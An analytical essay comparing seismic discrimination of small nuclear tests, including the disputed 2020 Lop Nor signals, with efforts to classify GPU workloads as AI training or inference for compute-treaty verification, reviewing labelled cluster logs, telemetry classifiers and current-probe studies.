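*Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on earthquakes, mine blasts and other mining-related events around Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. Networks trained on local labels reached at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling apart any two of the three types, which the P/S ratio did not. A network trained on explosions and earthquakes in the United States stayed below 90 per cent in separating Kiruna's earthquakes from its mine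 blasts.

Swedish rock might explain the weaker result, but the explosions also differed. The American explosions were single charges in boreholes near the surface, while the Kiruna mine ripple-fires its charges at depths of 800–900 m.

| | Single charges near the surface | Ripple-fired blasts 800–900 m down |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Training data | No data |
| Kiruna | No data | Test data |

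Because two of the four boxes were empty, Rathnayaka and colleagues could not tell whether geology, blasting style or depth made the American network less accurate at Kiruna. If the network recognised a few single borehole charges fired there, geology would probably not be the main problem. The error rate on earthquakes alone is another partial check, because a mine's firing method doesn't affect earthquake signals. There is some reason to suspect blasting style, because Harris and colleagues found that it shifted P/S ratios within the Kola Peninsula.

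The cause determines which data a monitor should collect. If the local rock is the main problem, a network for a new region needs recordings of local earthquakes, which are usually available. If the type of explosion matters more, those recordings won't solve the problem, and calibrating on quarry blasts may cause the network to misclassify nuclear tests.

When local labels exist, researchers can take a network trained elsewhere and train it a little further on them. *Deep learning and transfer learning of earthquake and quarry blast discrimination* reports that a network trained on data from southern California classified 92 per cent of single recordings from that region correctly. After further training on a much smaller set from eastern Kentucky, it reached 97 per cent there and outperformed a network trained on the Kentucky data alone. But this method needs a catalogue from the new region,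 as *Effective u.s. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling* notes, and the places that most concern a test-ban monitor may have no confirmed explosions of the right kind. Srivastava (2026) still counts poor performance outside the training region among the main weaknesses of purely data-driven classifiers.

Old recordings of nuclear tests avoid the need for substitutes. In *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination* (2025), Barama and Kong adapted a network trained on distant recordings of nuclear explosions to stations 5 to 20 degrees away, or roughly 560 to 2,200 km. They separated the training and test data by source location and explosion because countries often tested repeatedly in the same places. Accuracy was around 90 per cent and was slightly lower at regional distances than at long range. Extra measurements such as the dominant frequency of the P wave brought only small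 gains.

Testing on new locations is stricter than testing on a random split, and this test used nuclear explosions, which are the right kind. Still, a new location can be another hole at a test site already in the training data. The held-out set had 1,044 nuclear and 1,000 earthquake recordings, and the nuclear recordings came from far fewer than 1,044 explosions. Because the two classes were nearly equal in size, the 90 per cent result also overstates how useful the method would be at a data centre that receives hundreds of earthquakes for every explosion.

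### North Korea's tests and the Ms:mb line

North Korea supplied something seismologists rarely get: announced nuclear tests at a site that had played no part in setting the existing rules. The International Data Centre's Ms:mb screening used this line:

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.20

The Centre can screen out an event whose Ms is clearly above the line. The 2006 test had no Ms, so the rule did not apply to it. The 2009 test, with an mb of about 4.5 and an Ms of about 3.6, fell slightly on the earthquake side of the line. Because the rule allows for measurement error, a narrow crossing isn't always enough to screen out an event, but the line was clearly in the wrong place for this explosion.

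In 2012, the British seismologists Neil Selby, Peter Marshall and David Bowers re-examined the screening rule and proposed a new line:

Ms = mb − 0.64

| Test | mb | Ms | Old line at that mb | New line at that mb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

The old slope worked for the large explosions that dominate the archives but failed when extended to small ones. The two lines cross at about mb 6.2, so they hardly differ for large explosions, but at mb 4.5 they are 0.43 units apart.

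The source model behind MDAC suggests why the slope of Ms against mb changes with event size. In a small event, the roughly 1 Hz waves used to measure mb are below the corner frequency, so mb and Ms should increase together, with a slope of about 1. In a large event, these waves are above the corner frequency, so mb increases more slowly than Ms and the slope is steeper.

Under the new line, an mb 4.5 earthquake needs surface waves about 2.7 times larger than before to be screened out, so more small earthquakes stay on the list of possible explosions. That is a reasonable trade-off for an organisation that most wants to avoid missing tests.

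Selby, Marshall and Bowers already knew about the 2009 test, so its position below the new line is no evidence that the line works. The tests from 2013 onwards are fairer trials, but they all took place at the same site, and there are too few of them to show that misses are rare.

The tests also increased the number of local earthquakes. Phelan (2026), in *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*, reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 local quakes since testing began, far more than in any earlier period on record. Seismologists can now compare a suspicious event with many earthquakes from the same area, although those on faults that the tests disturbed may not look like ordinary earthquakes.

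One such event caused confusion on 23 September 2017, three weeks after the largest test. China's earthquake administration called a magnitude 3.4 event a "suspected explosion", while a South Korean official thought it was natural. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'*, the head of the test-ban organisation considered it unlikely to be man-made and compared it to a collapse eight and a half minutes after the test. The organisation could make that comparison within hours because it already had a recent local example of an event that was neither an ordinary earthquake nor an explosion.

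### The Kara Sea earthquake of 1997

On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. American officials already knew of activity at the Russian test site there and suspected a nuclear test. Newspapers reported their suspicion before the end of the month.

Better location estimates soon put the source under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the test site. Norwegian seismologists found a much smaller event in the same area about four hours later that looked like an aftershock. The P/S ratio also suggested an earthquake. At Kevo, a station in Finland that recorded both events, the 1997 event had far stronger S waves relative to its P waves than the last Soviet nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya, in October 1990. In November, the CIA accepted an outside panel's conclusion that the event was not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity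 at the test site.

The comparison depended on Kevo having recorded both events. Ringdal (1996) faced the same constraint with an event at Novaya Zemlya on 13 June 1995. He relied on the ARCESS array in northern Norway because only it had clearly recorded both that event and earlier confirmed nuclear explosions. Opening a better station after a country stops testing improves detection, but the new station will have no recording of a local nuclear explosion to compare new events with.

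The 1990 test was more than 100 times larger in amplitude than the Kara Sea event, so the P/S comparison alone would have left some doubt. The evidence from the event's location under the sea and its apparent aftershock did not depend on how small explosions behave. If better location estimates had put the event beneath the test site, the dispute might have lasted much longer.

### The signals of 22 June 2020 near Lop Nor

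On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. Eleven days later, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nor test site, recorded by a station about 720 km away in Kazakhstan. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". China called the accusation "completely groundless" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

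Yeaw put it more cautiously in Geneva on 23 February. An Associated Press report in Newsday quotes him describing "a probable explosion based upon comparisons between historic explosions and earthquakes". He also said the signals indicated a single charge rather than a typical mining blast. The public American case therefore rested on calibration. Yeaw declined to say whether the government had other intelligence on the event.

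The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs the monitoring network, had answered the first accusation on the day DiNanno made it. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more and had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (CTBTO, 2026).

A second statement, CTBTO (2026), reported on 17 February that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said these data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, since a network can detect an event without being able to identify it.

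The second statement also gave positions for the events, about 59 km apart. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that two closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion and the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. A collapse should happen where the explosion did, so if the positions are right, the events were not an explosion and its collapse. But the positions may well be wrong. At a distance of 720 km, an error of 5 degrees in the estimated direction moves the source by 63 km. Errors of that size would mean the events could still be an explosion and its collapse, but would also make it hard to be sure that either event took place at the test site. Both published positions are roughly 100 km from the areas where China carried out its known underground tests.

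Ben Dando, head of seismology and verification at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, told Brumfiel that the ratios of the different waves were consistent with an explosion. But he said the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event was still possible.

In Kong and colleagues' 2024 data, about 65 per cent of explosion recordings and 10 per cent of earthquake recordings had a P/S ratio above 1. If the same were true at the Kazakh station, a single ratio above 1 would multiply the odds of an explosion by 6.5. An analyst who had considered an explosion and an earthquake equally likely would then put the chance of an explosion at 87 per cent, while one who had considered an explosion a hundred times less likely than an earthquake would put it at only 6 per cent. The real figures for a station 720 km away could be quite different, but the analyst's starting assumption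 would still matter a great deal.

### From explosion to nuclear test

Even if the event was known to be an explosion, it would not have to be nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of only a few to several tons could have caused the shaking. Dando's estimate was perhaps tens of tons. The magnitude-yield formulas for the Soviet and American test sites differ by almost the same amount. For an mb of 2.75, the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tons and the Nevada formula about 36. Both formulas are based on much larger explosions at sites other than Lop Nor.

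If China muffled the explosion in a large cavity, as American officials allege, the true yield could be much higher. If the cavity reduced the seismic signal by as much as in the Sterling test, the Semipalatinsk formula would give more than a kiloton. The plausible yield therefore ranges from a few tons to over a thousand tons, depending on the rock and the size of the cavity.

In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, Rombach (2026) starts from an American estimate of 10 tons and assumes that decoupling reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, which gives a true yield of 200–400 tons. Rombach then argues that a yield this high strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted chemical experiments are smaller. This reasoning is close to circular, because the high yield follows only if China decoupled the explosion, and a country would do that mainly to hide a nuclear test. Without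 that assumption, the estimate is still 10 tons, the size of the DAG-4 charge.

Rombach nevertheless considers the overall evidence inconclusive, as does the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026). The treaty permits large conventional explosions and experiments with nuclear material that stop short of a chain reaction, and PISM adds that either could have been mistaken for a test.

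Satellite images have not settled the matter either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that a test could have happened elsewhere on the site, or in a tunnel without leaving anything visible from above.

### Kitov's search for smaller events

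The only event that the Centre's reviewed bulletin lists in the wider region that day is a different one, an earthquake at 10:38 UTC, 80 minutes after the disputed signals and well to the north-west of the test site. The bulletin gives it an mb of 3.87, while EMSC (2020), the European earthquake centre, lists it at 4.2. A difference of 0.3 between catalogues is ordinary, so the second decimal place of "2.75" should not be given much weight.

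In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) looked for events missing from the region's bulletin, which contains more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025 but is complete only down to about mb 4.0. Kitov used waveform cross-correlation to search three days of data, 21–23 June, for signals with the same shape as those recorded from 76 well-observed past events. This method can find signals too weak for an ordinary detector.

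The search produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly through the day. Most were also in places with a history of seismic activity. Kitov concluded that most were probably mining blasts or other industrial activity. The disputed signals, at 9:18 UTC, also fall within those hours.

Mining is therefore a serious alternative to the American account. Yeaw's claim that the signals indicated a single charge is meant to rule it out, but ripple-firing is hard to recognise in a weak signal, and some industrial blasts are single charges.

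Kitov's results do not show whether the 9:18 signals came from an explosion or an earthquake. The 30 events come from automatic processing, so they still need an analyst's review, and Kitov does not match any of them to those signals. The method also works better in places where earlier events have occurred. At regional distances, a recording of an earlier event can help find new ones only within several kilometres of it, so the method might miss a test in a previously quiet spot.

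### Which known events could settle it

The confirmed nuclear explosions at Lop Nor were much too large to compare closely with the 2020 event. Lori Dengler, a seismologist writing for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), counts ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. Even the smallest was 2.15 magnitude units above the 2020 event, so its waves were about 140 times larger.

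These tests are very useful for identifying a larger event. An mb 4.8 event occurred close to the test site on 27 February 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that its waveforms resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of the nuclear tests. They could identify it as an earthquake because regional stations had recorded both local earthquakes and nuclear tests of about the same size.

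There are no confirmed explosions at magnitude 2.75 for a local comparison. Analysts can use the large tests and correct for size, but small explosions have higher corner frequencies, and small nuclear tests may be shallower or in different rock. The North Korean tests showed how a rule that fits large explosions can fail for smaller ones, even over a much narrower range of sizes. Decoupling adds another unknown, which the September 2026 chemical experiment in Nevada may help reduce, although the rock there is different.

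Local earthquakes are a more realistic source of calibration data. With enough small ones recorded at the same station, analysts could at least test whether the 2020 event was unusual. They would first have to confirm that the recorded events were earthquakes and not mining blasts. This is difficult for events this small, because the international bulletin misses many of them and Kitov suspects that industrial activity is common at that size.

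China could improve the data considerably by sharing recordings from the China Earthquake Administration's large network of seismometers, which outsiders mostly can't use. The geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have more detailed recordings, and urged China to point others to them. Data from a few closer stations could fix the position and depth of the two events, and a depth of 10 km would rule out an explosion. But Yeaw, giving the American account, said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its Nevada site. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites an earlier State Department complaint that China had blocked the test-ban organisation's access to data from its sensors.

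A site inspection would be better evidence than any seismogram, but the treaty provides for inspections only after it enters into force. A calibration shot would be easier to arrange. If China fired a 10-ton chemical charge at Lop Nor and announced the time and place, the station in Kazakhstan could record a known explosion of about the disputed size, along the same path as the disputed signal. The treaty's voluntary notices wouldn't cover such a shot, because 10 tons is far below their threshold.

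## Labelled records of computing workloads: cluster logs and staged runs

Labelled workloads should be far easier to get than labelled explosions, because anyone who rents a GPU can run a known program on it and record what the chip does, whereas a calibration shot at Lop Nor would need China's permission. Some researchers work out what past jobs on a computer cluster were from its logs, much as seismologists do with events in a catalogue. Others stage the jobs themselves, as the Source Physics Experiment staged explosions. Cluster logs contain many more jobs, but their labels are usually weak or missing.

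### The MIT Supercloud jobs

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an early public collection of more than 2 terabytes of logs from an MIT cluster with 448 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Only about 2 gigabytes, covering 3,430 jobs, are labelled. To label them, the team ran well-known neural networks on the cluster and noted which network each job was training. The labels are therefore reliable, but they come from staged jobs rather than the everyday work of the cluster's users.

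According to MIT, the cluster recorded seven measurements from each GPU every 100 milliseconds, including power, temperature and memory use. The challenge was to use 60 seconds of these readings from one GPU to identify which of 26 neural networks it was training.

The best result came from a simple method. The team reduced each recording to 28 numbers, which describe how much each reading varied and how closely each pair of readings varied together. They gave these to a random forest, a classifier that takes the majority vote of many decision trees, each fitted on a different random sample of the data. It identified the right network for 93 per cent of recordings from the middle of a job, a strong result given that the most common network accounts for only about 7 per cent of the jobs. In the first minute of a job, no method exceeded about 83 per cent, perhaps because loading data looks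 much the same whichever network follows.

The 93 per cent figure may be somewhat too high. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings. Tang and colleagues used 80 per cent of the data for fitting and 20 per cent for testing, but they describe no rule for keeping all of a job's recordings in the same set, so the test may have included recordings from jobs used in fitting.

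A bigger limitation is that every labelled job is a training job. The seismic equivalent would be a catalogue of explosions, labelled by type of explosive, with no earthquakes in it. The results show that a GPU's readings reveal a lot about what it is doing, but they can't show how often a classifier would mistake inference or ordinary scientific computing for training. The mix of jobs is also dated. About 86 per cent trained image networks, and the only language models were BERT and DistilBERT, which are very small by current standards.

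### Labels in the logs of working clusters

In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, Weakley, Michael and colleagues analysed 295,470 user jobs that requested GPUs on two Indiana University systems between July 2020 and March 2023. About 53 per cent of the jobs never used a GPU, so a request for a GPU is poor evidence that a job used one.

To find out what the other jobs were doing, the team used XALT, which records the programs each job runs and listed 645 of them. A panel of experts used this list and the descriptions of the research projects to judge which programs belonged to AI work. Their labels didn't depend on the GPU readings, although they rest on judgement.

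The labels are also too coarse to separate training from inference, though they do separate AI from other computing. Python programs accounted for more than 99 per cent of the running time that the panel classed as AI, and a Python program can train a model, run one, or do both within an hour.

Software records are much more informative as labels when each program has one purpose, such as a chemistry package, than when the program is a general-purpose AI library. Gallo, White and colleagues at the University at Buffalo used software records to label jobs on scientific clusters, and found that widely used applications had characteristic signatures in the performance data.

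The Indiana team also found that when two jobs ran side by side on the same machine, each using one GPU, the system sometimes recorded the activity of both GPUs for each job. The team fixed this by collecting data only from the GPUs assigned to each job. Without the fix, some jobs would have had the right label attached to the wrong readings, which harms a classifier as much as a wrong label does.

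Companies have published logs too, mostly to help researchers study job scheduling. Google's logs replace job names with scrambled codes. Microsoft's Philly log comes from clusters that its teams used to train neural networks, so "training" is a fair guess for any job in it, but nobody verified the jobs individually. Alibaba's GPU log mixes training and inference, and names the model type for only some jobs. AIST's *AAIC Workload* (2022) covers a Japanese AI research cluster in 2017 and 2018, and states only that many of the jobs "are expected" to be deep-learning training. Such labels are presumed, like those of Israelson's explosions.

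| Log | What identifies a job | True workload label? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud, labelled part | The team ran a known network | Yes, but all are training |
| Indiana University | Program names and project descriptions | AI or non-AI only |
| Microsoft Philly | The purpose of the clusters | No, only a presumption |
| Japanese research cluster | The purpose of the cluster | No, only a presumption |
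| Alibaba | Type of model, for some jobs | Partial |
| Google | Scrambled job name | No |

None of these logs can be used to calibrate a classifier to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari cite the MIT and Indiana work as evidence that classifiers can separate machine learning from other computing, but the MIT data contained no other computing and the Indiana team didn't build a classifier. The first good evidence on whether classifiers can make either distinction comes from experiments in which researchers ran every type of workload themselves.

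### 1,404 staged runs on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, using about 117 GPU-hours, on nine models of NVIDIA GPU that ranged from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. Some runs used a single GPU and others up to eight in one machine. (Rahman and Tajdari give conflicting totals for the number of distinct workloads, but their counts of runs add up.)

| Kind of run | Runs |
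|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 446 |
| Training, disguised | 421 |
| Language-model inference | 264 |
| Other inference, such as speech and images | 88 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other non-AI work | 14 |

The undisguised training runs used models ranging from small image networks to language models with 70 billion parameters. The inference runs included DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters each.

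The software cuts the nine telemetry readings into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 features from each window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average, spread and maximum of each reading. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a reading resembles its own values some seconds earlier. The remaining 34 include the ratio of power to utilisation, the rate at which memory use grows, and the share of time the chip is idle.

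Autocorrelation is useful because training repeats the same steps. Suppose a GPU repeats a five-second cycle, drawing 700 watts for four seconds and 400 watts in the fifth. Each reading matches the one five seconds before, so the autocorrelation at that delay is 1. At delays of one or two seconds it is −0.25. A GPU that answers user requests as they arrive would usually show no such regular pattern. But with one reading a second, the monitor can't resolve cycles shorter than two seconds. A training step on one GPU often takes less time than that, so the classifier must rely on slower patterns and on averages.

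The classifier consists of two random forests, each with 400 trees. The first uses all 166 features to classify whether a workload is machine learning. If it is, the second classifies it as training or inference, using only the shape and rhythm of the readings and not the absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari removed the levels because they reflect the particular chip and model more than the type of work; for example, a level that is high for a laptop is low for a B200.

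Rahman and Tajdari also had evidence that a simple threshold would fail. Training occupies a characteristic range of arithmetic intensity, which is the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. On an H100, 101 of 286 inference set-ups (35 per cent) fell inside that range, so no threshold on this measure would separate all honest work from training. They chose these set-ups as difficult cases, so the 35 per cent isn't a false-alarm rate for ordinary inference. Logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each feature, was right 89.8 per cent of the time. The random forest was right 98.2 per cent of the time because it can use combinations of features.

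The forest detected 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Of the windows it flagged, 97.4 per cent were training. About 54 per cent of all the windows must therefore have been training, so the 97.4 per cent figure would be far lower in a data centre where training is rare.

Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline for undisguised workloads, but the figures come from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised, so the test must have included disguised training. They also report that with data from all nine GPU models, the classifier made no errors on new runs of undisguised workloads. That would leave the false alarms unexplained, because the inference and non-AI runs were never disguised. Fitting the classifier on disguised training may have made it more likely to flag ordinary inference.

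Classifying new runs is an easier test than classifying new workloads, because the classifier may have been trained on the same program running on another chip. When Rahman and Tajdari held out each undisguised workload in turn, accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent. This is the most useful figure for predicting the classifier's accuracy on an ordinary program it was not trained on, provided the program resembles the ones they chose.

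The results for training on several GPUs are harder to interpret. During this training, the GPUs constantly exchange parameters and gradients (the calculated changes to the parameters) over a fast link called NVLink. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to recognise this traffic, but none of the nine readings measures it. The only link they measure is the slower one between the GPU and the rest of the computer. The classifier must have detected side effects of the NVLink traffic, such as changes in power while the GPUs waited for each other, and nobody knows whether those would look the same on machines with a different link.

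### A current probe on one H200

By contrast, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one signal from one chip, with extremely fast sampling. Their 930 ordinary recordings last five seconds each, for a total of less than 80 minutes. For each of 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, they recorded ten runs of inference and ten runs of each of three kinds of training. These were full fine-tuning; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of added parameters; and gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each update. That makes 170 recordings of inference and 510 of training. The other 250 cover the 25 non-AI workloads.

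This design's advantage over the larger study is that, for a given model, the training and inference recordings use the same chip and generally the same batch size, so most of the differences between them come from the task. Seismologists wanted this kind of comparison from the Rock Valley project, which was to set off an explosion where earthquakes had occurred.

The probe is a coil that senses the changing magnetic field around the GPU's power cables. It detects only current fluctuations above about 34 Hz and misses steady current, so it can't measure how much energy the chip uses. The classifier uses 30 features, 22 of which describe how the fluctuations are spread across frequencies. Like the telemetry classifier, it first predicts whether the workload is AI and then whether it is training.

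The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on models that were not in its training data. Labelling everything as "training" would have been 55 per cent accurate. The macro-F1 score, which accounts for missed detections and false alarms and weights the three classes equally, was 0.955 out of 1, so the high accuracy doesn't come only from the largest class.

The optimizer update makes training stand out more than anything else. The reason is how little calculation it involves for each number the chip has to fetch. For most of the models, one training batch had 8 sequences of 512 tokens (word fragments), or 4,096 tokens. The forward and backward passes together need about six operations per parameter for each token:

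6 × 4,096 ≈ 24,600 operations per parameter

The optimizer update happens once for the whole batch and needs perhaps a dozen operations per parameter. But the chip has to fetch each parameter, its gradient and usually some running averages, and write the new values back. If this comes to 20 bytes per parameter, the chip has to move 160 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. An H200's memory can transfer about 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update takes about 33 milliseconds. During that time the arithmetic units are mostly idle because the data hasn't arrived, and the current drops.

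Inference has no update phase, so a brief, deep dip that recurs at every step is good evidence of training. The update also has more of its fluctuation at low frequencies. The main reason to use a faster instrument is that one reading per second would blur a 33-millisecond dip almost completely.

The instrument can be much slower than the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, though. Almost all the signal from AI workloads lay below 20,000 cycles a second. When they reduced the sampling rate from about 10 million to 38,000 samples a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. A monitor could probably use cheaper equipment and store much less data.

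Gargiulo and Kulp published all the recordings. Rahman and Tajdari published the source code for their workloads, so other groups can repeat those runs on their own hardware.

### Self-reported readings and a verifier's own instrument

The telemetry test had two classes and used held-out runs, while the probe test had three classes and used held-out models, so their accuracies of 98.2 and 97 per cent don't show that telemetry is better. The practical differences between the two methods are more informative.

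| | Telemetry | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Nine readings, including power and memory | Changes in supply current |
| Samples per second | 1 | Up to 10 million |
| Who controls the measurement | Software on the operator's machine | The verifier |
| Access needed | Remote | Physical, at every GPU |
| Hardware tested | Nine NVIDIA models | One H200 |

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe's speed allows much shorter recordings. This adds little for ordinary workloads, because the telemetry classifier was still 98.15 per cent accurate with five-second windows. The probe's advantage is that the operator can't rewrite its readings.

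Rahman and Tajdari checked that the telemetry is accurate when nobody interferes with it. They plugged a desktop computer into a household smart plug and compared the GPU's reported power with the power drawn at the wall. Across 13 ordinary workloads, including an idle baseline, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported, on top of about 76 watts for the rest of the computer. Individual readings typically differed from this linear fit by 38 watts. The GPU's reports were therefore accurate on average, at least on this one desktop.

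Whether this is good enough depends on who is being monitored. A cloud company controls the GPUs its customers rent, so a customer can disguise a program but can't easily alter the readings. An AI developer with its own data centre can disguise the program and alter the readings. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari say the chip would need three protections: readings that the operator's software can't change, a cryptographic signature on the data sent to the monitor, and a way to prove that the monitoring program is the right one. Their results assume that all three work. Current chips don't meet these requirements. According to Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues, even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log of its own use.

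Someone has to install a probe on every GPU, protect it from tampering and probably keep staff on site. The probe may also reveal too much private information, so an AI company might refuse to let an inspector use one. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and even users' text. Sampling 38,000 times a second instead of 10 million might ease the concern, but nobody has shown how much private information remains at the lower rate.

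### Tests that don't need trusted readings

A verifier with neither trusted telemetry nor a probe can still send the GPU a problem and time the answer, a method that Monfared's group tested. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer comes late.

The experiments used four kinds of problem on two NVIDIA chips, the older T4 and the H100. Three of the problems load different parts of the chip: a search for a number with a rare property, a calculation that has to proceed one step at a time, and large matrix multiplications. All three slowed down when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally slowed them more. However, the GPU has to keep working on the problems, which uses power and slows its main workload.

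The fourth method tests memory instead. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data, waits for a random interval, and then asks for a calculation that needs all of the data. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a model, fetching it back adds at least 350 milliseconds, which the verifier can easily measure. With a 72-billion-parameter model loaded, the H100 could not hold both the model and the data, and the answers came late. This check takes almost no computing time, but an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an honest user would have to give up about three quarters of it.

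All the tests with a competing workload used inference, so they show whether a chip is occupied but not whether it is training. The group set no thresholds and didn't measure false-alarm or miss rates. The method would be most useful for checking claims that a chip is idle or has a certain amount of free memory, but it can't supply labelled examples for a workload classifier.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), presented at a computer architecture conference, checks a different claim, about the size of a model during inference. It reads detailed counters inside the chip, such as the number of bytes each operation loads, and works out which model sizes could have produced those readings. The project's code (sept-usc, *Wave*) includes measurements of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three NVIDIA chips. In one test, the operator claims that the model is at least 0.75 or 1.25 times its true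 size, and the program should accept the lower claim and reject the higher one.

This could catch a cloud company that charges for a large model and runs a small one, or help enforce a rule on the size of models in use. But the data include no training runs, and Rahman and Tajdari report that the measurements slow a job by 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so it would take 13 to 54 times as long. That is too slow for continuous use in a working data centre, although an inspector might use the method for an occasional spot check.

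*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes another staged experiment, which tests whether power readings from a single GPU can distinguish the training of large language models from other work. It records the training of BERT and of ResNet-50, an image network, as comparisons. Rahman and Tajdari would label both as training, so anyone merging the two collections would first have to relabel one of them.

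### What the recordings leave out

The largest staged run used eight GPUs in one machine. A developer would need about 32,000 GPUs to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, assuming each performs 400 trillion operations a second. That total was the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. Rahman and Tajdari think that training will remain distinctive at that scale because the machines have to communicate so much. That seems likely, but it is a prediction, and the machines would communicate over different equipment from the links inside a single server.

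Large runs may also weaken the sign that worked best on the H200. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every five-second recording of training contained at least one complete optimizer update. Meta's published figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, trained in 2024, show that a real run may not be so convenient. It had 405 billion parameters, and each step used about 16 million tokens on 16,384 GPUs that each performed about 400 trillion operations a second:

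(6 × 405 billion × 16 million) / (16,384 × 400 trillion) ≈ 6 seconds per step

A five-second recording could miss the update. Large runs also usually divide the update among many GPUs, so each chip has less to do and the dip should be shorter. Longer recordings would capture the update, but only recordings from a large cluster can show what the dip looks like there. Seismologists have a similar problem when they apply what they learned from charges of a few tonnes to a kiloton explosion.

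The runs were short as well as small. Rahman and Tajdari's runs took 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each. A real training run lasts for weeks, and the developer regularly saves copies of the model, tests it, and restarts after hardware failures. Three-minute runs include few of these interruptions, so a classifier fitted on them might make errors when interruptions occur.

Neither study lists any reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and then learns from the scores they receive. Developers now use it heavily, and producing the answers takes much of the computing. Some GPUs in such a training run may only produce answers, which is inference by any physical measure, while others update the model. A treaty would have to specify whether to label the answer-producing GPUs as inference or training before anyone could collect the data.

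The gaps in the harmless workloads may matter even more. Commercial inference services handle many users at once, with requests of different lengths arriving at irregular times. Rahman and Tajdari name this kind of workload as a notable omission from their collection, along with data processing and predictive analytics. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover only prefill, not decoding, in which the model generates its answer one token at a time. Decoding is an especially important case to test because, like the optimizer update, it is usually limited by memory speed. Most of Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI workloads are single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting a list or multiplying matrices, rather than complete applications.

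These omissions make the 3.06 per cent false-alarm rate hard to apply to a real data centre. If most of a centre's GPUs serve customers, nearly all of its false alarms will come from work that the recordings barely cover. The true rate there could be lower or much higher. Published logs can't supply the missing data, because those from commercial clusters lack either true labels or the detailed readings a classifier needs.

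Finally, all of the staged recordings come from NVIDIA chips. Google trains models on its own processors, Amazon has designed chips called Trainium and Inferentia, and AMD and Huawei sell competing GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings come through NVIDIA's monitoring software, so a monitor would have to find equivalent readings on each of the other chips. A current probe would be easier to use on other chips, because every chip draws current, but its classifier would still need labelled recordings from the new hardware.

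## How new hardware, new software and deliberate disguise affect a workload classifier

The staged recordings come from small jobs on a few NVIDIA chips. A monitor would have to use a classifier fitted on those recordings to identify workloads on newer chips, in much larger jobs, under changing software, and perhaps when an operator is disguising them. Each of these is a distribution shift, and a classifier that stays accurate under one may fail under another. Researchers have tested changes of chip and deliberate disguise directly, but the evidence on larger jobs and newer software is mostly indirect.

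### Eight chips and a ninth

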